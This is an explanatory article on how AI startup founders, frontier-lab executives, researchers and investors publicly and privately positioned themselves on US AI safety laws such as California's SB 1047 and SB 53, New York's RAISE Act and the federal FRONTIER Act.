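# AI founders and researchers on AI regulation: private support, public silence and public opposition

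## What counts as supporting AI regulation, and who is being asked?

AI safety laws require the developers of powerful models to test them, disclose risks, report incidents or answer for severe harm. In the United States, such laws have come mainly from state legislatures. People who build AI have been involved from the start, some asking for these laws and others organising against them. Some reports describe founders and laboratory employees who approve of safety laws in conversation, which is hard to reconcile with reports that the industry fought the best-known of these bills, California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

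Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, recalled on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, that people working at AI laboratories and some startup founders had first asked him to discuss AI safety, and that the bill grew out of a series of dinners and salons with them (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He also said that laboratory employees and other tech workers came up to him in the street to thank him for the bill, and that some of the people who told him a draft looked reasonable before he introduced it later opposed it.

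In public, however, more than 130 startup founders and the startup incubator Y Combinator signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", LAist reported. Trade groups for the largest companies had opposed the bill since its introduction, and its critics also included partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

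Wiener has a stake in the matter, and he names nobody. People who stop a senator in the street to thank him are also a self-selected group, since those who disliked the bill had less reason to approach him. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which opposes the bill, says its supporters are a small part of the AI world, mostly within effective altruism (a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk), and nearly everyone else is against it. If that is correct, the founders who signed the letter simply meant what they signed. But both accounts could be true of different people, or of the same people answering different questions.

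### The laws in outline

Newsom signed California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, in autumn 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety and security protocols and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects employees who reveal critical risks. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law creates no new liability for harm, though the state attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. The law is also mild in that a company with no safety policy can comply by saying it has none, as Wiener confirmed in an interview. He expects embarrassment to deter companies from doing this.

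New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, in a version that required less of developers than the one the legislature had passed, according to Caitlin Andrews of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final amended version dates from March 2026, and its obligations begin on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Registration opened in November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit the same month. Illinois has enacted a third such state law, which starts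 in 2027.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers far more than frontier models. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Those developers give their safety plans to a public authority in confidence, whereas SB 53 makes them publish a less detailed version. The Act as adopted allows the European Commission to fine these developers from August 2026.

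Congress has considered several times whether federal law should override, or preempt, state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation. A later White House framework, described by Biometric Update, would bar states from regulating AI development on the ground that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years. They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It combines independent audits and incident reporting for the largest developers with a single national standard in place of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's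 office.

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in late November 2026, when Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan bills on independent testing and liability. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says such bills are unlikely to become law while President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, remains in office.

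### The people behind the word "industry"

Most AI startups train no frontier model. Their founders build products on models supplied by frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The state laws above place few duties or none on these founders, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act stressed that it would leave startups alone. Regulation can still affect them indirectly. If a rule makes a laboratory liable for what customers do with a modified model, the laboratory may release less, and the startup loses the models it builds on. Opponents of SB 1047 made roughly this argument. These founders have no employer to fear, but they must go back to investors for money every year or two, and some investors have publicly taken sides.

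Legislators write these laws with the founders and executives of frontier laboratories in mind. They too answer to investors, but a chief executive also speaks for the company, so it is hard to tell a personal opinion from a corporate position that lawyers have reviewed. Their companies also face immediate legal risk. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

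Laboratory researchers have none of these legal duties, but they depend on their employer and often on the value of its shares. They also see the models before anyone outside does, so their opinions about risk carry unusual weight. SB 53 protects them somewhat more than before. Wiener pointed out that it covers whistleblowers who report dangers even when the company has broken no law, which older whistleblower law did not.

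Other laboratory staff work in sales, operations, communications or policy. They may not know the models as well as the researchers do, and some are paid to comment publicly on legislation. A lobbyist's testimony against a bill is good evidence of the company's position but almost no evidence of the lobbyist's own view. Any count of "employees" that combines these staff with researchers needs to be read with these differences in mind.

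Universities seldom punish their researchers for an opinion on a state bill, but many academic researchers have ties to industry. Geoffrey Hinton, who backed SB 1047, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who opposed it, had both worked at Google.

Tech workers in general are by far the largest group and the easiest to poll. A programmer at a bank has no investor to please on this subject and probably no employer with a view on it. Wiener cites polling in which tech workers favoured SB 1047 more than the general public did. Even if the polling is sound, it doesn't show what founders or OpenAI researchers thought.

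### Levels of support

"Supporting regulation" can mean at least four things. The weakest is believing that governments should regulate AI somehow. The second is supporting a type of rule, such as compulsory disclosure, outside audits or liability for harm. The third is supporting a named bill, with its particular definitions, thresholds and penalties. The fourth goes further than the bills discussed so far. It is supporting a coordinated slowdown, or pacing, which means controlling the speed of AI development across all leading developers.

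Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has also founded and invested in AI companies, holds one of these positions but rejects another. "There are sensible proposals for AI regulations," he told Fortune (2024), but he said SB 1047 was not one of them. He stated both views openly, and they are consistent. But someone who heard only the first at a dinner, and later saw Ng's name among the bill's critics, might well conclude that he had gone back on a private view.

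AI bills can differ greatly. A founder content with SB 53 could sincerely oppose the proposed successor to New York's law, which would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing resources AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A slowdown raises a legal difficulty, because companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. A suit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of making such an agreement, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). An executive might therefore favour a slowdown required by statute but have good legal reasons not to propose one to a competitor.

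Supporting a stronger level of regulation also does not always mean supporting the weaker ones. Someone who wants a slowdown may reject a disclosure law as a distraction, and someone who wants a strong federal law may oppose every state one. A single bill can also combine measures that people view differently. A vote for the FRONTIER Act, for example, is a vote both for audits and for displacing state rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) judged the bill better than the earlier draft but called for critical changes, objecting to the override of state rules and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. A yes-or-no survey question about support would miss most of that position.

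### Public acts and their exposure

A joint letter spreads the risk among its signatories, but it also leaves a permanent, searchable list of their names. The risk to each person depends mostly on who opposes the signatory's position. The founders who signed against SB 1047 did so alongside Y Combinator, an investor in startups. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* describes more than one hundred AI workers who publicly backed the bill, most of them contradicting their employers. The wording also matters, because a general statement commits its signatories to very little. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had signed an open letter from the Center for AI Safety, but Semafor noted in August 2024 that he had not weighed in on SB 1047.

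Writing or speaking alone under one's own name is more exposed than joining a group, but some people do it. Wiener's office collected endorsements of SB 53 from Steve Newman, a co-founder of eight startups, and from the chief executives of two AI companies, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit and Darius Emrani of Scorecard. These few endorsements show that some founders can voice support, but not how common such support is among founders. Jessica Newman, a researcher at Berkeley, endorsed the bill "in her personal capacity", which separates her view from the institution's while still drawing on some of its standing. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom The Nation (2024) quoted in favour of SB 1047, had already left OpenAI and so could not lose his job there for speaking.

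Testifying before a legislature probably exposes an employee most, because the witness appears in person, on the record, and can be asked about the employer's internal practices. Federal law makes public the name and employer of anyone who donates more than $200 to a candidate, but a donation to an advocacy group can often stay private.

A company can also endorse a bill, as Anthropic did when it became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED. The firm then takes the risk of a public position, and employees can agree without risk to themselves, although any who disagree now take a risk by speaking out. Companies that dislike a bill can oppose it less publicly through trade associations. KQED found in 2024 that Silicon Valley's lobbying groups had mostly kept their concerns about California's AI bills inside Sacramento, with SB 1047 the notable exception. A company that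 is publicly silent about a bill may therefore support or oppose it.

### Telling concealed support from disagreement

Private support is approval of a law or policy that a person does not express publicly under their own name. Stigma is the loss of standing, trust or opportunity that follows from being identified with a position. People may keep their support private because they fear stigma, lack time, or believe that one more name would change nothing. Preference falsification means publicly stating a preference other than the one held in private, because of social pressure. A founder who likes a bill conceals that view by saying nothing, and falsifies it by signing a letter against the bill to stay on good terms with an investor.

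Outsiders can't tell a falsifier from an honest opponent, since both have signed the letter. The most direct evidence would be two statements by the same person about the same text, one private and one public, with nothing in between that could have honestly changed their mind. Wiener's story about the draft comes close, but someone who said it "looks reasonable" may have only skimmed it and been polite to a powerful senator. They may then have read it properly three months later, or heard a lawyer's opinion of it. Private remarks aren't necessarily sincere either, since dinner guests can feel pressure to agree with their host.

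Evidence about groups can avoid some of these problems. If fear of exposure holds down support for a bill, support should rise when the same kind of people answer anonymously, most of all among those with the most to lose. If people simply disagree with the bill, anonymity should make no difference. People who leave a laboratory or sell a company offer a second check, provided their stated views shift soon after the pressure lifts and no new argument explains the shift, though they may have differed from their colleagues all along. Amendments help test whether opponents mean their stated objections. Someone who objects to a liability clause should soften when the legislature removes it, and an opponent who finds a new objection each time probably had another reason from the beginning. That reason could be an investor's displeasure, or just as easily a sincere dislike of any law at all.

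## How did founders and researchers take sides on California's SB 1047?

The legislature rewrote SB 1047 repeatedly during 2024 while founders, companies and researchers were choosing sides, which makes it possible to see who changed position when the text changed. The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on 28 August, the Senate accepted the amendments 30–9 the next day, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The August version was milder on most points than the May version, but eight more senators voted against it. The yes votes fell by only two, so most of the new opponents were probably senators who had not voted in May.

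### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", initially defined as those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that further trained a covered model also had duties if the extra training was large enough and cost more than $10 million. Most startups spend far less than this, so the bill placed no direct duties on them.

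Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime; or other harms of similar gravity. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

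That ban went well beyond disclosure, although the standard for most of the safety duties was "reasonable care", a term from negligence law. The developer had to take the precautions that a careful company would take, but did not have to guarantee that nothing would go wrong.

The bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the attorney general a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Only the attorney general could sue over the safety duties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just above the cost threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million, plus any damages. Companies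 renting out large amounts of computing power had to identify their customers. The bill also protected whistleblowers in much the same way as SB 53 later did.

### Wiener's account of the bill's origins

Wiener is the main source for how founders and researchers behaved before the bill became well known. He told Frazier and colleagues in 2025 that he published an outline after the dinners and salons, about six months before the bill itself. He texted the link to people he expected to like it and others he expected to dislike it, including venture capitalists and senior people at tech companies, and heard almost nothing back.

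He then sent out the draft. Some recipients called it reasonable but later opposed the bill, and others barely replied. He introduced the bill in February 2024 and remembers about three months of near silence. Then a few accelerationists, who want AI development to move as fast as possible, attacked the bill from prominent Twitter accounts, and the fight began. Although people thanked him in the street, he lost supporters over the fight and called it "exceptionally painful".

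This is one interested party's recollection, given a year after he lost, but other sources support parts of it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources from the campaign for it, quotes a New York Times report that the idea came from AI salons in San Francisco. According to the Times, the guests included activists and amateur philosophers as well as researchers and entrepreneurs. So the gatherings did take place, but people who attend such events are not a cross-section of the industry. The blog also credits the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action, with much of its detail. Laboratory staff may have prompted the bill without having much say in its contents.

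In a letter written during the dispute over the bill, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told Y Combinator that it had been among the first organisations he contacted in 2023 and that he was still waiting for its detailed suggestions. That part of his story is more credible because he was writing to the people best placed to contradict it.

His memory of silence fits the startups, which had become louder only in the month before Bloomberg Law reported on them in June 2024, but the big companies' trade groups had opposed the bill from the start.

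Most of the later amendments narrowed the bill, so changes to the text are unlikely to explain why people who had found the draft reasonable later opposed it. Wiener suggests that people were busy running companies or assumed the bill would soon die. He never says that they still secretly approved of it.

### The founders' letter and the threat of jail

Y Combinator's letter against the bill appeared in June 2024. Most accounts say more than 130 founders signed it, while Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, citing Politico, reports roughly 140 startups. The signers argued that people who misuse AI tools should be held responsible, since developers cannot predict every use of their tools. Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) also quotes the argument that California relies heavily on taxing capital gains,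 so losing even a few AI startups to other states could hurt its finances.

The most disputed claim in the letter was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) traced this to a clause, in the bill at that stage, that required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they had complied.

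Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, and that an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model does not count. He called the claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. Lovely, a critic of the campaign against the bill, called it flatly untrue in *Lies and deception*. The claim was false as worded, but Wiener acknowledged that an executive who deliberately lied to the state could have faced prosecution. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) described the clause more accurately. It objected to possible imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities, but omitted that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate.

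Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned against the bill through podcasts, social media posts and a website. Its partner Anjney Midha concentrated on liability, telling readers in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that developers would be legally responsible for how others used or modified their models. Wiener answered that injured people could already sue developers under ordinary tort law, and that the bill's own liability was much narrower. In a reply to Wiener dated 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a16z granted that he meant to protect Californians but maintained that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in AI.

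In an August 2024 interview, Wiener also accused people at the firm of telling developers that the bill would send them to prison (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*). The a16z statement he had quoted in his July letter was milder, referring to civil "and in some cases criminal" liability. He considered that misleading too, because it suggested that startups were covered.

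Both firms presented themselves as defenders of small companies against a bill that would entrench the market leaders, according to Transformer's article criticizing them, *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Transformer pointed out that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill and that many opposed it. This is a good reply to the charge that large companies had designed the bill for their own benefit, but it doesn't address the founders' more modest worry that large companies would react by sharing fewer of their models.

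The letter's 130 signatures are good evidence that many founders opposed the bill as they understood it in June 2024, but weaker evidence of what they thought about compulsory safety testing for the largest laboratories. A founder who believed the sentence about jail had a sincere reason to sign, but might have felt differently about the bill as Wiener described it. That founder was neither hiding approval nor rejecting the actual text. Others may have signed because of the letter's other arguments, which did not depend on the perjury clause.

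### Who moved when the bill changed

Wiener had already accepted several changes to the bill by July. He had added the $100 million floor to exempt startups, and he had clarified that developers need not be able to shut down copies of a model that had left their possession, which mattered to people who release models openly.

The largest changes came in August. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the legislature deleted the perjury clause and replaced the sworn certification with an ordinary statement to the attorney general. It also cut the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications. A smaller edit changed the test for release from whether a model "can" cause critical harm to whether it "will". The legislature also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty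 of reasonable care. One change made the bill stricter by moving the first compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026.

Anthropic's view of the bill improved after the legislature amended it. In July, the company had offered to support the bill if it was changed, including by abolishing the Frontier Model Division. After the amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although he added that parts of it still seemed concerning or ambiguous.

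OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, after the legislature had agreed to the main concessions. Its letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), emphasised the company's support for federal regulation. Senator Wiener's office replied in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision" of the bill. That omission looks bad for OpenAI if its real complaint was about the bill's contents, but no amendment could satisfy someone who thinks Congress should make the rules. Sam Altman had asked Congress for AI regulation in May 2023, as Fortune recalled. The timing of OpenAI's opposition alone can't settle whether its objection to a state law was sincere.

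The main companies' positions, drawn from The Markup, Astral Codex Ten and the companies' own letters, were as follows.

| Company | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules |
| Google | Opposed it as making California an unattractive place to develop AI |
| Meta | Opposed it as a deterrent to innovation and to releasing models openly |
| Microsoft | Wrote to lawmakers as one of the bill's opponents |
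| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then judged the benefits likely greater than the costs |
| xAI | Supported it, as did its owner, Elon Musk |

The Nation reported in mid-August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Anthropic was therefore negotiating amendments on its own behalf while belonging to a group that opposed the bill.

### Founders and companies in favour

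Some founders supported the bill publicly. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, wrote to Newsom as a company that depends on other firms' AI models. It argued that the bill was right to regulate the few companies building the largest systems and would not burden smaller developers. Simon Last, one of Notion's founders, also argued for the bill in an article under his own name. Notion's position directly contradicted the Y Combinator letter, which claimed that this kind of business would suffer. But Notion was already large and well established, so its example is weak evidence about founders still looking for a first investor.

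Imbue, a smaller AI company, supported the bill even though it thought it might one day build models large enough for the bill to cover. It said careful safety practices had not stopped it from competing.

Musk was the best-known supporter. He backed the bill even though it was likely to cover his company and he had earlier insulted Wiener in public. Astral Codex Ten especially welcomed his support, because opponents were presenting the bill as the work of Democrats hostile to progress, and nobody could plausibly call Musk that. But he is a poor guide to other founders, because he was used to giving unpopular opinions, did not depend on any particular investor's approval, and was competing with OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

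### The employees' letter

Employees of AI companies had influenced the bill before they endorsed it. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google publicly called for better protection for people who report dangers inside AI companies. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month, opens with a passage from current and former employees of frontier companies about AI's risks. The committee then recommended stronger whistleblower protections, and these were added to Wiener's bill.

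A second group wrote to Newsom on 9 September, while the bill was awaiting his decision. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for them. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported around 120 signers who were current or former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while Tech.co reported 113. The named signers included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI.

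About a third of the letter's signers worked for companies that opposed the bill. The San Francisco Standard counted 37: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Tech.co cited these figures but presented the letter as a revolt by more than one hundred workers against their employers. Many of the other signers had left those companies or worked at Anthropic, whose leadership largely favoured the bill by then. Keele had even less of a conflict, since Musk had endorsed the bill. Some signatures were anonymous, so they aren't evidence that those signers were willing to support the bill publicly.

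The 37 signatures still show that some AI lab employees supported SB 1047 and were willing to say so. Those at OpenAI signed less than three weeks after the company formally opposed the bill, so they almost certainly knew they were disagreeing with their employer. The signatories also supported a specific law, with audits and penalties, which is a much firmer commitment than saying that AI needs regulation.

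It is harder to say how many colleagues agreed with them. Fifteen people were a tiny share of OpenAI's staff of well over a thousand. The others may have opposed the bill, supported it without saying so, never seen the letter or had no opinion. Supporters of the bill organised the letter and had no reason to record refusals, so the signatures show only the minimum level of support.

### The veto

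In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that developers needed safety protocols with enforceable consequences. But he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

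Astral Codex Ten dismissed this reasoning, saying that nobody had opposed the bill for regulating too few small models. That is fair to say of the founders, who complained that the bill might reach too far. But many opponents shared Newsom's other objection, that the law should consider how people use AI, and the blog mocks his reasoning without giving that objection enough attention. The blog's sources blamed lobbying by wealthy investors close to the governor, but they had just lost to those investors, and their account gives no direct evidence of what changed Newsom's mind, if anything did.

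### What changed with SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Wiener said it included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it. Wiener began SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. He added disclosure rules after the group reported in 2025.

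He told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 had been a liability law that "didn't fly", while SB 53 was largely a transparency law. SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement, its compulsory yearly audits and its duties on companies that rent out computing power. In September 2026, Newsom signed two other bills that set out a framework for independent auditing.

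Senator Wiener made much the same argument for SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, saying that he was only writing into law what the laboratories had already promised to do. His office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that all companies would compete on equal terms. The warmer reception in 2025 therefore had little to do with a change in his argument.

Anthropic had written a guarded letter on SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53 outright. The individual founders and chief executives on Wiener's list of supporters came from outside the largest companies. OpenAI still preferred federal or international rules but softened its position. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state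 law. OpenAI's letter to Wiener a year earlier had the word "OPPOSE" in its heading.

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for concentrating on the largest models, but he signed SB 53, which also applies to the largest developers. Either that objection had mattered less than he implied in his veto message, or the experts' report had given him the evidence he said was missing in 2024. The parts that Wiener removed probably mattered too. Support in the legislature hardly changed, with a last floor vote of 30 to 9 on SB 1047 and 29 to 8 on SB 53.

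Speaking up may not have become any easier by 2025. The whistleblower protections cannot have helped, because they were not yet in force and do not cover people who merely endorse a bill. National politics had arguably become less welcoming. Alan Rozenshtein, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested to Wiener that momentum had moved away from the AI safety movement over the previous six to twelve months, and Wiener agreed that it had to some extent. If speaking up was no easier, the lighter text better explains the companies' change of tone, and it matches what Anthropic had said it wanted.

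There is much less evidence about individual founders. A founder who stayed silent on SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53 may have preferred the milder law, or may have liked both and faced less pressure the second time. These explanations overlap, because a mild law gives investors and trade groups less reason to campaign, which reduces the pressure on founders who disagree with them.

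## What can it cost a founder to support a safety law?

If a founder publicly backs a law that investors are fighting, the main risk is losing the next round of funding. The founder could also lose recruits, customers, an accelerator's help and a reputation for good judgement. These losses are hard to document because an investor who turns a founder down rarely has to say why.

### The next funding round

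Most young AI companies spend more than they earn and live on venture capital. The National Venture Capital Association's *Request for Veto* (2024), which asked Newsom to reject SB 1047, called this money "high-risk, long-term equity investments". A startup sells shares in rounds. One firm usually leads a round and sets the price, and others follow. New investors ask the existing ones about the founder, and if the existing investors decline to put in more money, the new ones wonder why. One annoyed investor can therefore do more damage than the size of its investment suggests. This can happen without any threat, because a partner choosing between two similar companies may prefer the founder who seems easier to work with.

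But venture firms compete for promising companies, and a partner who passes on one because of a state bill may watch a rival make a fortune from it. Investors also disagree about regulation. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* described the split in late 2023, when a group set up by General Catalyst and other venture firms published voluntary AI guidelines. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm a16z, responded to the group's pledge with "Absolutely not". Axios added that venture capitalists announce their values partly to market themselves to founders. If so, founders also influence investors, and a16z may oppose regulation so loudly partly because this appeals to many founders.

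Founders sometimes share their investors' views. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) points out that Fei-Fei Li's Fortune article criticising SB 1047 did not mention that a16z had recently backed her billion-dollar startup. That is a fair complaint about disclosure but poor evidence of pressure, since a16z may invest in people who already agree with it, and nothing suggests that Li ever liked the bill.

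### Accelerators and founder networks

An accelerator such as Y Combinator gives very young startups a small investment, a few months of advice and access to earlier founders, who often become customers, refer engineers or invest. For someone with no track record, these introductions can be worth more than the money. They are also easy to withhold. An accelerator could punish a founder for an unpopular opinion without expelling them, by giving a slightly less enthusiastic recommendation, and the founder would never find out. There is no public evidence that Y Combinator has treated anyone this way.

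There is better evidence that founders hear about legislation from their investors. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener complained that the two firms had spread their claims about SB 1047 "to startup founders and the public at large". The firms also spoke on founders' behalf. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, Midha said that startups, founders and investors all felt "blindsided".

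A founder who first learns of a bill from a trusted investor may come to sincerely oppose it. Dependence on investors would then affect what the founder thinks as well as what they are willing to say, and there would be no private support to uncover.

### "Bootleggers", "doomers" and "EA"

Andreessen argued for distrusting supporters of AI regulation in an essay in June 2023 and on a podcast soon afterwards. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023) reports that he compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which was supported by "Baptists" who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining the country and "bootleggers" who expected to get rich from a ban. In AI, he said, the bootleggers were big companies that wanted "a government-protected cartel". He argued that compliance would take more lawyers than startups and open-source developers could afford. Andreessen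 sat on the board of Meta, and his firm declined to say which companies he meant.

He was trying to explain why Sam Altman and other executives had just asked Congress to regulate them, which companies seldom do. But his scheme has no place for a well-informed supporter with nothing to gain. Under it, a founder who supports a rule looks like a bootlegger if the company would profit and a dupe if it wouldn't. Contrary evidence did little to remove the suspicion. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* complains that opponents kept calling the bill a big-company plot after OpenAI, Google and Meta had all come out against it.

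The same post reports the closest thing to a documented financial loss. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics used it to allege a conflict of interest. But Hendrycks was running a campaign for the bill, which is a much larger role than a founder adding a name to a list, and he gave up the shares himself rather than losing them to an investor.

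Opponents also insult supporters for their outlook. A "doomer" expects AI to end in catastrophe, and a "decel" wants to slow it down. Both insults are favourites of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that formed largely in reaction to effective altruism (EA). Its adherents met privately, spread their ideas through memes and called the other side Luddites, according to Axios. By June 2024, developers and engineers who sympathised with the movement were trying to organise opposition to SB 1047, Bloomberg Law reported. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI* argued "in terms founders will understand" that Wiener had timed his August amendments like a product launch, to promote a bill that served only doomers.

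Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, wrote "EA just doing EA things" when shown a list of EA-affiliated organisations that supported the bill. Some of those organisations had received money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, so a successful founder's backing did not spare them the EA label.

Tan was dismissing advocacy groups, and he threatened no one. Still, a young founder reading his post could reasonably conclude that the head of the best-known accelerator would label supporters of the bill as EA, whatever they thought of its clauses. That label could hurt a company recruiting engineers who want to build quickly, though it could help one that sells to cautious customers such as banks. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

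Opponents of the bill also took abuse. Lovely wrote that a16z's founders and partners had "brazenly lied" about it. Wiener told Goldman that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". A founder who disliked such fights had a good reason to avoid taking either side.

### The investors' own reasons

a16z calls its policy programme an agenda for "little tech", meaning startups as opposed to the giants. Its central argument is about fixed costs. A company with five employees and a company with fifty thousand may need the same audit, but only the second already employs people who can handle it. In McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, a16z's case is that government should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone, since laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection already apply to AI. McCune compares AI bills to the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking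 law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, and says that more than a thousand community banks have closed since. The worry about fixed costs is sound, although small banks had been disappearing for decades before that law, so the number of closures alone proves little.

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that he was not against all regulation. He said that an a16z fund lasts ten years and would miss its target returns if AI boomed and then crashed because it had harmed people. This is a believable reason for an investor to want some rules. It suggests that what a founder risks by supporting a rule depends heavily on the rule. A founder who called for tougher penalties for AI-assisted fraud, for example, would be agreeing with a16z.

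Lovely's reply to the "little tech" argument is that SB 1047's $100 million threshold already spared startups, and that a16z had invested in OpenAI. The threshold did not reassure founders who expected it to fall. Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, told Goldman that he had read every version of the bill and that officials "could move the threshold up or down". He also objected to the perjury clause. Jeffries opposed the bill under his own name, and there is no reason to think he was hiding a different view.

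### The October 2025 dispute

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture. He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded that the company sold its models to tens of thousands of startups and had no reason to harm them, and that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted smaller companies.

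Sacks was repeating Andreessen's bootlegger argument, this time with the authority of the government. Clark and Amodei are founders, so this was a case of founders suffering for their support of a law, though only for an unpleasant week or two. Anthropic went on to raise billions of dollars over the following months, which a startup with six months of cash left could not count on doing.

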